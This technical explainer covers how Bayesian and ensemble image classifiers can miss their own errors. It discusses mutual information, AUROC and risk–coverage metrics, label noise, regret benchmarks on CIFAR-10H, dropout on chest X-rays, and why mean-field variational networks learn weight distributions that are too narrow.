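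$$\text{accuracy among accepted inputs} = \frac{8{,}850}{9{,}000} = 0.983$$

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{8{,}850 + 350}{10{,}000} = 0.92$$

The error rate on the accepted inputs is 150/9,000, or 1.7%. The combined score counts predictions that are either correct and unflagged or wrong and flagged.

The combined score is 0.92 even though 150 of the 500 errors (30%) went undetected, because correct, unflagged predictions make up nearly all of the score. A method that flagged nothing would miss all 500 errors but score 0.95, because its score would equal the classifier's accuracy. Flagging 1,000 images at random would score 0.86.

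The same thing happened in Mukhoti and Gal's experiments with dropout. Using mutual information instead of the entropy of the averaged prediction raised the combined score from 0.79 to 0.83, but lowered the share of wrong patches that were flagged from 0.90 to 0.67. Each threshold was the mean validation uncertainty. From the three published scores, we can calculate that entropy flagged about 29% of all patches and mutual information about 20%. With either measure, roughly three in ten flagged patches were wrong. Much of the difference therefore comes from how many patches each threshold flagged, and a fair comparison would flag the same number of patches with both measures.

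The combined score also counts a correct but uncertain prediction as a failure. *We Know Where We Don't Know* (2019) objects that a prediction can be both, since the network may correctly classify an input that lies far from the training data. Mukhoti and Gal themselves accept that a network can be rightly unsure about a rare class and still classify it correctly. The share of errors flagged is the most useful of the three scores for finding undetected errors. It needs a margin of error, which is about ±0.04 when 350 of 500 errors are flagged, but would be ±0.20 for a class with only 20 errors.

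The next step is to plot mutual information for the errors alone, because in a histogram of all 10,000 predictions the 150 undetected errors would be hard to see among 8,850 correct ones. A logarithmic axis helps because the values may range from 0.00001 to 0.5 nats. Plotting mutual information against the confidence of the averaged prediction, with the ceiling drawn as a curve, also separates the confident errors from those where total uncertainty would still be high enough to alert the user.

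### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

The cross-table describes a single threshold. Two common tools cover all thresholds at once.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{error}} > u_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{error}} = u_{\text{correct}})$$

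A value of 1 means that every error ranks above every correct prediction, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the user accepts more predictions. Sort the N test inputs from least to most uncertain and write e = 1 for an error and e = 0 for a correct prediction. Coverage is the fraction of inputs accepted, and risk is the error rate among them:

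$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)} \quad\text{at coverage}\quad \frac{k}{N}$$

In the constructed example, the risk on this curve is 1.7% at 90% coverage. At full coverage, it is 5%, the overall error rate.

Many errors can go undetected even when the AUROC is high. The constructed cross-table could have any AUROC from 0.65 to 0.98, depending on the order within the flagged and unflagged groups. Gogulapati's results show a similar gap on real images. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and its confidence separated them from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.923. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident predictions removed 425 errors, or 60%, and left 283. The most confident half of the test set contained only 8 errors, which are the ones to examine here.

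Researchers often reduce the risk–coverage curve to its area, AURC, where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. An error at position r in the sorted list raises the risk at every later point, so it adds about ln(N/r)/N to the area. Among 10,000 inputs, an error in tenth place counts ten times as much as one in the middle. The paper proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by all N inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is the average rate of undetected errors over all coverages, and the error in tenth place counts only twice as much as the one in the middle.

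Because AURC gives extra weight to confident errors, a handful of unusual images can decide a comparison between methods, even though that weighting may seem desirable when searching for such errors. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout scored better on AURC than a rival method that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors.

AUROC can compare several uncertainty scores for one model, but it cannot by itself rank different models. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) points out that each model makes its own errors, so each AUROC measures success at a different task. A model that makes only a few errors that are very hard to spot may have a lower AUROC than a worse classifier whose many errors are easy to spot.

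### Tiny values can still rank errors well

AUROC and the risk–coverage curve depend only on the order of the uncertainty values, so neither would change if every mutual information were a thousand times smaller. If every error had a mutual information of 0.0004 nats and every correct prediction 0.0001, AUROC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.1 nats would flag none of the errors.

A report of "near-zero epistemic uncertainty on errors" can mean two things. If the errors have low uncertainty but correct predictions have even lower uncertainty, a lower threshold can flag the errors. If both have the same low uncertainty, no threshold can separate them. You can't tell which case you have by applying a threshold copied from another method or dataset.

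Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the share of inputs rejected instead of by a fixed threshold. In deployment, the user should choose the threshold that flags, say, the top 10% of validation inputs and then keep it fixed. Always flagging the top 10% of new inputs would accept 90% of the predictions even on a day when nearly all of them were wrong.

Tiny mutual information values can still rank inputs well, even though almost identical samples seem to contain little information. The two-class approximation p(1 − p)s²/2 gives one explanation. If the logit spread s is the same for every input, mutual information falls as confidence rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as confidence does and the disagreement between samples contributes nothing to the ranking.

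You can check whether such a ranking is reliable by splitting the weight samples into two halves and ranking the inputs by the mutual information computed from each. If the two rankings differ greatly, much of the order is sampling noise. Many exact ties at zero are another warning, because AUROC gives each tied pair half a point regardless of which input is the error.

### Compare errors with equally confident correct predictions

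To find out whether disagreement adds anything, compare errors with correct predictions that have the same averaged confidence:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles.
2. Within each decile that contains several errors and several correct predictions, compute the AUROC of mutual information.
3. Average the results, weighting each decile by its size.

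An average near 0.5 means mutual information adds nothing to confidence for this purpose. A value well above 0.5 means the samples disagree more on errors than confidence alone would predict. The deciles must be narrow, especially near a confidence of 1. Otherwise confidence still varies within each decile, and the average can rise above 0.5 just because mutual information is correlated with confidence.

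This comparison can change how we interpret a result. In the retinal photographs described earlier, mean mutual information was twice as high for severe cases graded healthy as for healthy eyes graded correctly. If the network was also less confident about the severe cases, that alone might account for the difference. Using Monte Carlo dropout on the same task, Toure and Stephens found that rejecting predictions by plain entropy worked much better than rejecting them by mutual information, scoring 0.249 against 0.425 on a measure where lower is better. They attribute this to useful information in the aleatoric part of the entropy, which mutual information leaves out.

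The most thorough published test of this kind perturbs images rather than weights. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six slight changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or a little blur, and measured how far the logits moved. They grouped images into deciles by margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Across 84 runs with pretrained networks, logit movement separated errors from correct predictions within deciles with an average AUROC of 0.515, and in 47 of those runs it did no better than chance. The share of changes that left the predicted class the same did little better, at 0.535.

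Kalita and Singh also looked separately at predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 images per run with 15 errors among them. On these predictions, the stability of the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.508, while the margin still reached 0.773. Some errors that look undetectable may therefore be visible in the logits of a single run.

An inequality explains the result. A change can alter the predicted class only if the margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. On ordinary images, the logits moved about as far for errors as for correct predictions, so the margin mostly determined which predictions changed. The proof uses only the two sets of logits, so it also holds when new weights cause the movement. It does not show whether logits move further on errors when the weights change, and finding out would require running the decile test on each method. The nearest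 evidence in the paper comes from ensembles of five output layers on top of a shared network. Their best score, the confidence of the averaged prediction, reached an AUROC of 0.854, against 0.851 for a single output layer, and mutual information did no better.

### Check the labels

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a good network will classify it as a cat with high confidence, and its weight samples will all give the same answer. The test then counts a confident error with near-zero epistemic uncertainty, although the network was right. Such cases are concentrated in the part of the test set that this search covers, because nothing in the images makes the network uncertain.

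Even a few wrong labels can change the measured results. Suppose that 48 of the 150 undetected errors in the constructed example are correct answers to mislabelled images. Those images make up less than 0.5% of the test set. Correcting their labels leaves 452 errors, of which 102 are undetected. The share of errors flagged rises from 0.70 to 0.77, and the error rate among accepted inputs falls from 1.7% to 1.1%, without any change to the network.

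This is a realistic worry for common test sets. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of two methods on CIFAR-10, one of them Monte Carlo dropout, and found that the images were either ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Unusual images of this kind decided their AURC comparison.

People should relabel every undetected error, mixed at random with a similar number of equally confident correct predictions, without seeing the network's answer or the original label. Relabelling only the errors would bias the result in the network's favour, because predictions that match a wrong label would still count as correct. Relabelling sorts the undetected errors into three groups: wrong labels, which are removed from the list; ambiguous images, where the network should have spread its probability over several classes; and clear images that the network got wrong, which are the genuine cases.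 Some datasets already include many human labels for each image, which also makes it possible to estimate regret directly.

### What other test sets reveal

An ordinary test set may contain too few genuine cases to study, and it resembles the training data. Three other kinds of test set help. The software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) supplies several corrupted and out-of-distribution sets, and the measures for rejecting uncertain predictions. In each case, the threshold should stay at the value chosen on the ordinary validation data, because a deployed system would have no labels to adjust it with.

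Corrupted sets contain ordinary test images with noise, blur or similar damage added at several levels of severity. The labels are known, so you can check whether mutual information rises as accuracy falls. If errors increase while mutual information stays the same, the number of undetected errors grows with severity. Results for different kinds of damage should be kept separate. With noise on CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, and their score for stability under small image changes detected errors better than the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. With blur, it did worse by about 0.04. An average over all corruptions hid both effects. You should also check that people can still recognise the damaged images, since otherwise the original label no longer describes what the network received.

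Test images from classes that were rare in training show whether the weight samples agree on mistakes caused by unbalanced training data. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from a training set and tested on a balanced test set. The share of birds and cats classified correctly fell from 77% to 9%. Yet their predictions stayed the same under 82% of the small image changes, down slightly from 87%, so the network had become stably wrong on these classes. Weight samples might behave differently, but the test is easy to repeat with them. Overall accuracy fell only from 86% to 75%, so the share of errors flagged needs to be calculated separately for each class.

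Out-of-distribution sets contain none of the classes the network knows, so every prediction on them is wrong. The useful figure is the share of predictions with high confidence and low mutual information. On these sets, AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones. Ashukha and colleagues consider this AUROC comparable across models because every model has to separate the same two sets of images. The confidence of a single run is a good baseline. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, it separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.890, and from the more similar CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 0.853.

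## Which methods miss the most errors in published comparisons?

The family of stochastic-weight methods that misses the most errors varies between comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and methods that randomise only the end of a network perform worst. On a collection of face photographs, however, one version of dropout does better than every other stochastic-weight method.

Direct evidence is scarce. Toure and Stephens, and Manchingal and colleagues, report average disagreement on errors, but only for one or two methods at a time. The larger benchmarks measure how well each method ranks inputs by uncertainty, which is only indirect evidence of how low the uncertainty values are. None of the benchmarks discussed here counts the wrong predictions whose mutual information falls below a threshold.

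### Regret measured with repeated labels

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to measuring which methods miss the most errors. It tests mutual information as a forecast of regret, the loss a prediction incurs beyond that of a perfect predictor, by comparing it with the actual regret.

One label per image is not enough to measure regret. Suppose a network is shown a blurred animal and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the label is "dog". The loss is 0.92 nats. If 60% of people would call the animal a cat and the rest a dog, the prediction is perfect and the regret is zero. If everyone would call it a dog, the regret is the full 0.92 nats.

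CIFAR-10H solves the problem with about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The share of people who chose each class stands in for the true probabilities p. The regret of a prediction q then depends on the loss:

$$\text{log loss: } \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c} \qquad\qquad \text{0/1 loss: } p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{predicted}}$$

Here p_top is the probability of the class that most people chose, and p_predicted is the probability of the network's answer. If 90% of people say "cat" and the network assigns it a probability of 0.55, the log-loss regret is 0.29 nats, but the 0/1 regret is zero because the answer is still right.

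The 0/1 version is closer to a count of errors. It is positive only when the network's answer differs from the most common human answer, and largest when people nearly all agree. Ambiguous images therefore add little to it, and a single wrong label barely changes it.

Fifty votes give only an estimate of the truth. The measured regret also includes mistakes that no setting of the network's weights could avoid, and mutual information isn't designed to predict those.

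Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on ten datasets. These were CIFAR-10H, eight image collections from the DCIC suite (with subjects such as plankton and tree species), and APPA-REAL, in which several people guessed the age of each face. The sampling methods drew 20 weight samples, and the deep ensembles had five members. Each method was scored using a regret–coverage curve, which is a risk–coverage curve with average regret in place of the error rate and predictions sorted by epistemic uncertainty. The score is the area under this curve, rescaled so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

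The table gives the scores for the stochastic-weight methods and the deep ensemble. DropConnect works like dropout but switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Each rate is the probability of switching off a given weight or unit. The log-loss columns use mutual information, and the DCIC columns are means over the eight datasets for networks trained on one label per image.

| Method | CIFAR-10H, log | CIFAR-10H, 0/1 | DCIC, log | DCIC, 0/1 | APPA-REAL, absolute error |
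|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.173 | 1.017 | 0.416 | 0.566 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.375 | 0.184 | 0.811 | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.476 | 0.969 | 0.930 | 0.591 | 0.791 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.347 | 0.820 | 0.406 | 0.731 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.868 | 0.918 | 0.855 | 0.567 |
| DropConnect, rate 0.5 | 0.552 | 0.744 | 0.868 | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.726 | 0.872 | 0.690 | 0.486 |

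SWAG has the best log-loss score on CIFAR-10H and the worst on DCIC, where it does slightly worse than a random order. Dropout at rate 0.5 ranks last on CIFAR-10H but first on APPA-REAL. Mean-field variational networks are the most consistent, ranking first or second of the seven in every log-loss and absolute-error column.

The rescaling removes differences in accuracy, which still matter to a user. On CIFAR-10H, SWAG was wrong on 10.0% of the images and the variational network on 10.9%, compared with 4.1% for the deep ensemble. Without the rescaling, the area under the log-loss curve is 0.112 for SWAG, 0.136 for the deep ensemble and 0.175 for the variational network. The other four lie between 0.191 and 0.228, with dropout at rate 0.5 again last. The ensemble moves from fourth to second because it makes fewer mistakes.

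### When every weight sample picks the same class

The 0/1 scores need a different epistemic estimate from mutual information. It is the expected 0/1 regret, calculated by treating each weight sample in turn as the truth:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_c p_{t,c} - p_{t,\hat y}\right)$$

Here ŷ is the class with the highest averaged probability. If every weight sample ranks ŷ first, the estimate is exactly zero, however much the probabilities vary. In the simplified version of Manchingal's airplane example, even the outlier gives "automobile" a probability of 0.66, so this estimate would be zero.

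Paplhám and colleagues accept inputs with tied estimates in random order, so a method whose samples never disagree about the class scores 1. The last-layer Laplace approximation scores 0.969. If its samples disagree about the class on very few inputs, this score is roughly the share of all 0/1 regret that falls on inputs where the samples are unanimous, because the regret–coverage curve stays flat at that level until the last few inputs. About 97% of Laplace's 0/1 regret would then come from errors on which all 20 samples gave the same answer, compared with about 87% for dropout at rate 0.1. The approximation is rougher for the other methods, whose samples probably disagree more often.

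Both methods introduce randomness near the network's output. The Laplace approximation covered only the last layer, and the benchmark applied dropout at rate 0.1 by inserting a dropout layer just before the last layer of a trained network. A third method, which attaches several output stages to one shared network, scored 0.950. SWAG, variational networks and deep ensembles, which vary the weights throughout the network, scored between 0.173 and 0.347.

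The pattern is weaker on DCIC. Dropout at rate 0.1 (0.855) is again much worse, but Laplace (0.591) is about level with the variational network (0.578).

### The choice of measure can matter more than the method

For the 0/1 loss, total uncertainty is one minus the confidence of the averaged prediction. Sorting the same CIFAR-10H predictions by this score improves Laplace from 0.969 to 0.103, dropout at rate 0.1 from 0.868 to 0.100, and the deep ensemble from 0.347 to 0.066. All seven methods now lie between 0.066 and 0.121.

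Many of the errors on which all samples agreed must therefore have had lower confidence than most correct predictions. The epistemic estimate missed these errors, but a user who also looked at confidence could have caught many of them. The benchmark does not show how many were confident errors.

With the log loss, the choice matters much less. In theory, mutual information is the part that should forecast regret, but the aleatoric estimate ranked regret slightly better for all seven methods, with 0.450 against 0.478 for the deep ensemble and 0.501 against 0.540 for dropout at rate 0.1.

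One reason may be that noise and regret occur on the same CIFAR-10 images. Paplhám and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric uncertainty, computed from human labels, and actual regret. Even perfect estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would therefore be highly correlated on CIFAR-10, which weakens the case that Mucsányi and colleagues made from the high correlation between the two estimates. In their 2024 benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods on tasks including out-of-distribution detection and estimating label noise. They found that different methods suited different tasks, but they did not measure regret.

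The criticism also holds on data that allow a fairer test. On two DCIC datasets, the images with the highest expected loss are often not those with the highest regret, so separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty could help. But for the typical method, the best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% closer to the optimum than the best single estimate on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other.

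Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, also found that results depend on the measure. The *probly* software library supplied the methods for the regret benchmark, and the two papers share authors, so they are not fully independent. When the researchers rejected predictions on ImageNet by total uncertainty, an ordinary single network was highly competitive. When they used epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution images, the single network fell clearly behind deep ensembles and several other methods.

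The ImageNet rejection test provides little information about undetected errors, because a method could do well on it even if its samples never disagreed about a wrong answer.

Active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to select the examples people label next, offers a more direct comparison of measures. On two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues found that selecting by total uncertainty consistently gave more useful examples than selecting by epistemic uncertainty from the same method. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, possibly because its images contain little label noise. Here too, the results depended on the measure computed from the samples as well as the method that produced them.

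### Detecting unfamiliar inputs gives a different ranking

Papers often support an epistemic uncertainty estimate with results on out-of-distribution detection. Paplhám and colleagues found that this test ranks methods quite differently from log-loss regret. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between the log-loss regret scores and detection AUROC was 0.18 for similar images, from CIFAR-100, and 0.04 for very different images, such as handwritten digits and textures.

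Random variation in training doesn't explain this, since the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93. But with only fourteen methods, any correlation below about 0.53 is compatible with no relationship, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.04 means little. The result also depends on the loss. Rankings by 0/1 regret correlated with the two detection rankings at 0.53 and 0.34, and on APPA-REAL the corresponding figures for absolute error were 0.64 and 0.47.

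SWAG and the variational network had the best regret scores of the seven methods in the table, meaning their uncertainty best identified avoidable loss on ordinary test images. But they were the worst at detecting the very different images, with AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.816, compared with 0.929 for the deep ensemble. Someone who chose a method by out-of-distribution detection would therefore have rejected both.

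The two tasks need different scores, even in theory. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is how common an input is in the unfamiliar set divided by how common it is in the training distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels, whereas regret does.

Rejecting predictions to reduce ordinary loss gave almost the same ranking as regret on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96. This is useful because a risk–coverage curve needs only one label per image. But the correlation was only 0.25 on one tree-species dataset, where the networks had learned from the full distribution of human labels and most of the remaining loss came from noise.

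### Dropout on chest X-rays

Dropout looks much worse in a medical imaging study. *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could identify failures on 25,596 chest X-rays, each labelled for 14 findings. With an EfficientNet-B4 network, dropout had an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than chance.

An image counts as a failure if its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the network's 14 probabilities and the labels, is in the worst quarter of the test set. A quarter of the images therefore fail however good the network is.

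These networks were badly overconfident to begin with. DenseNet-121, another network in the study, had an average Brier score of about 0.52, while always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. The training loss gave extra weight to rare findings, and the Brier score for hernia was 0.94. Since hernias are rare in these data, the network must typically have given an absent hernia a probability of about 0.97. Nearly every image therefore contains at least one confident error, so the failure label mainly separates images with more inflated probabilities from those with less inflated ones. An AUROC of 0.536 on this task is not evidence that dropout missed about half of the wrong diagnoses.

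It was also dropout's worst result in the study. The other figures vary with the network and the hospital data:

| Network | Test images | Dropout AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Same source as training | 0.536 |
| ViT-B/16 | Same source as training | 0.650 |
| DenseNet-121 | Same source as training | 0.664 |
| DenseNet-121 | CheXpert, another X-ray collection | 0.599 |
| DenseNet-121 | VinBigData, a collection much less like the training data | 0.764 |

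On VinBigData, dropout even beat the method Mahbub and colleagues propose, which scored 0.614 by comparing the prediction for a whole image with predictions for parts of it. They recommend dropout or ensembles for such cases.

On the DenseNet-121 task, the five-member deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.813 when scored by the entropy of its predictions, well above dropout's 0.664. When scored by the variance between its members, which is closer to a measure of disagreement, it reached only 0.658, no better than dropout.

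Even the ensemble's AUROC of 0.813 is hard to interpret. The entropy of a single network had an AUROC of 0.177, so it ranked failures strongly in the wrong direction. Reversing that score would give 0.823, close to the ensemble's result. Averaging five similar networks should not reverse the ranking, so the two entropies may have been calculated or oriented differently. If so, much of the ensemble's apparent lead over other scores comes from that difference.

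### How much can a single training run mislead?

Retraining a network from a different random start, or seed, changes its errors and its uncertainty. The regret benchmark used three seeds on CIFAR-10H, which is enough to separate some methods but not others. The standard deviation of the log-loss scores between seeds was 0.008 for SWAG, 0.012 for the deep ensemble, 0.033 for Laplace and 0.053 for the variational network.

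SWAG's lead over dropout (0.246 against 0.540) is far larger than this variation. Laplace (0.476) and the deep ensemble (0.478) are too close to rank. The two dropout rates and DropConnect are also mostly too close to rank, with scores between 0.540 and 0.557 and standard deviations of up to 0.016.

Rankings are less reliable on smaller datasets. With networks trained on the full distributions of human labels, the regret rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.41 on the plankton images and 0.02 on a set of MRI scans. Each seed also used a different part of the data for testing, so the variation comes from both the training and the choice of test images. Still, a paper that reported one run on the MRI scans could have ranked almost any method first.

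In the X-ray study, changing the seed had little effect on dropout's AUROC but a large effect on that of plain confidence. Across five DenseNet-121 networks with different seeds, dropout's AUROC stayed between 0.647 and 0.664, a range much smaller than the gap between DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B4. The AUROC of plain confidence was 0.401 for one seed and between 0.574 and 0.582 for the other four. The main comparison by Mahbub and colleagues uses the seed with 0.401, which makes low confidence look like a sign of success, although it was a weak sign of failure in the other four networks.

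## Why do variational methods learn weight distributions that are too narrow?

Variational methods often learn narrow weight distributions because their objective heavily penalises including weights that fit the training data badly, but hardly penalises leaving out weights that fit well. The mean-field approximation makes this worse because it cannot represent correlations between weights. Some common training choices narrow the distribution further. However, the width of the weight distribution does not alone determine how much the predictions disagree, and some variational networks are too uncertain.

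### The variational objective

Variational inference adjusts the means and variances of its approximate posterior, q(θ), to maximise the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(D\mid\theta)\right]}_{\text{fit to the data}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}}$$

The fit term is the log-probability of the training labels, averaged over weights sampled from q. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln(q/p)], which is zero when q equals the prior p and positive otherwise.

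As Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain, maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to the exact posterior. The reason is an identity:

$$\ln p(D) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\right)$$

The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the first term on the right must reduce the second by the same amount.

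The two terms of the objective push the variances in opposite directions. Noise in the weights spoils good predictions on the training data, so the fit term favours small variances. The prior term favours larger ones. For a standard normal prior, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, give the divergence in closed form. A weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes

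$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right)$$

With μ = 0, this is zero at σ = 1, 2.5 nats at σ = 0.05 and 8.7 nats at σ = 0.0001.

A simple calculation shows where the two terms balance. Suppose that moving one weight a distance δ from its best value raises the training loss, summed over all examples, by hδ²/2. Noise with variance σ² then costs hσ²/2 on average. Adding the prior term and setting the derivative to zero gives

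$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1+h}$$

A weight that has no effect on the training loss keeps the prior standard deviation of 1, while one with h = 999 gets a standard deviation of about 0.03. These values would be correct if all the other weights were known exactly. Because the other weights are also uncertain, a weight's true posterior can be much wider when it is correlated with them.

### Why the fit stays in one basin

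The divergence KL(q‖posterior) is an average over q. It becomes large if q gives probability to weights that have almost no probability under the posterior, but regions where q has no probability do not contribute to the average.

Suppose the posterior over a single weight consists of two equal bell curves with variance 1, centred on −5 and 5. A Gaussian that matches one of them exactly has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian centred on 0 with the posterior's full variance of 26 has a divergence of 3.7 nats, because much of its probability lies between the two curves. Averaging over the posterior instead of q would favour the wide Gaussian, with a divergence of 0.9 nats compared with 24.3 for the narrow one. But computing that average would require samples from the posterior, which variational methods are designed to avoid.

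In a neural network, the two curves correspond to two basins, which are regions of weight space around different low-loss solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated how much a method loses by staying in one basin. They trained image classifiers from several random starts, then sampled new weights around each solution in four ways, one of which added independent Gaussian noise to every weight. The sampled networks made predictions similar to those of the original solution, even when their weights were far from it. Networks from separate starts disagreed more at the same accuracy, and this advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

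Fort and colleagues suggested that this explains why variational networks perform worse, but they did not train any. Gillis and Trappenberg's classification of methods is consistent with this explanation, because the only methods they list as exploring several basins use several explicitly trained members.

Missing a basin makes a method underestimate epistemic uncertainty only if the networks in that basin make different predictions from the ones the method covers. Some basins contain only duplicates of networks already covered, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing any prediction.

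### Two correlated weights

Even within one basin, a mean-field fit can be far too narrow. Suppose the posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.0975}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.95 \\ -0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A correlation like this can arise when two input features almost always have equal size and opposite sign in the training data. The data then determine the difference between the two features' weights but only weakly constrain their sum.

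When q is a product of independent Gaussians, minimising KL(q‖posterior) gives each weight a variance of 0.0975, the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. The table compares this fit with the exact posterior. Dividing the sum and difference of the weights by √2 puts all directions on the same scale.

| Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight alone | 1 | 0.0975 |
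| Sum, (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1.95 | 0.0975 |
| Difference, (w₁ − w₂)/√2 | 0.05 | 0.0975 |

The exact variance along the sum is twenty times the fit's, and the fit's variance along the difference is about twice the exact value. For a general positive correlation r, the fit's variance is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − r) along the sum and too large by a factor of 1 + r along the difference. The first factor grows without limit as r approaches 1, while the second stays below 2.

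Keeping the correct variance of 1 for each weight would make the fit's variance twenty times too large along the difference between the weights, which the data constrain. Most weight samples would then match the training data poorly. This fit's divergence from the posterior is 8.1 nats, compared with 1.2 for the narrow fit.

Now consider an unusual input in which both features have the same sign, so that the prediction depends on the sum of the weights. Let the logit difference between classes A and B be 4 at the posterior mean, plus √2 times the sum of the two weights' deviations from their means. Numerical integration gives the following results:

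| | Exact posterior | Mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the logit difference | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| Share of weight samples that prefer B | 7.6% | practically none |
| Averaged prediction for A | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.16 | 0.004 |

If B is the correct class, a threshold of 0.1 nats would detect this error under the exact posterior but not under the mean-field fit. The narrow fit also makes the averaged prediction more confident, which lowers the maximum possible mutual information.

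### Training choices that keep the noise small

Training usually starts with variances far below the prior's, because large initial noise would make the early predictions almost random. *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) followed earlier work in setting the initial standard deviations to 0.0001, which seemed to give better results. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) used initial values of about 0.05 in one experiment and 0.0025 in another.

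The variances then take time to grow. Suppose a program stores the logarithm of σ, and the optimiser changes that logarithm by about 0.001 per step. Raising σ from 0.0001 to 0.05 takes about 6,200 steps, even if every step increases it. If training ends sooner, σ partly reflects its initial value rather than the data.

Early stopping could have the same effect. As one of Trippe and Turner's networks trained, its predictions on both training and test data improved and then got worse, while the variational objective kept improving. Stopping at the best validation score would have ended training before the variances settled. This is an inference from the training curves, since Trippe and Turner did not test how early stopping affects the variances.

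Many practitioners also multiply the divergence from the prior by a factor β below 1. In the calculation for a single weight, the balance then changes to

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\beta + h}$$

With h = 999, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 lowers the standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.010. This has the same effect as counting every training example ten times, so the weight distributions of a network trained on 50,000 images become about as narrow as if it had been trained on 500,000. A weight with h = 0 still has its prior variance at the optimum.

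Practitioners have a reason to use a smaller divergence term. Coker and colleagues cite evidence that it improves predictions, and suggest that it may counteract excessive regularisation. A setting that improves accuracy can also reduce the disagreement between weight samples.

### What the theorems show

Foong and colleagues proved that some mean-field networks cannot be uncertain where they should be. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. It takes two inputs, p and q, and a third input r on the line between them, and states that

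$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

where f is the network's output. The bound holds if the line passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than p and q are. It also holds if the line runs parallel to one input axis and crosses zero on it, with r closer to zero on that axis than p and q.

If p and q lie in two clusters of training data where the variance is almost zero, the variance at r must also be almost zero, however large the gap between the clusters. The family of distributions causes this limit, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove it.

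Part of the proof shows why independence matters. For fixed hidden weights, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where wᵢ are the output weights, b is the output bias, ψ is the ReLU function and aᵢ is the input to hidden unit i. Each squared term is a convex function of x, so this part of the variance cannot be higher in the middle of a line than at both ends. Correlated output weights would add negative terms, which could cancel the variance at the clusters but not between them.

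Foong and colleagues confirmed the effect on two clusters of data points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field network gave about the same uncertainty in both places.

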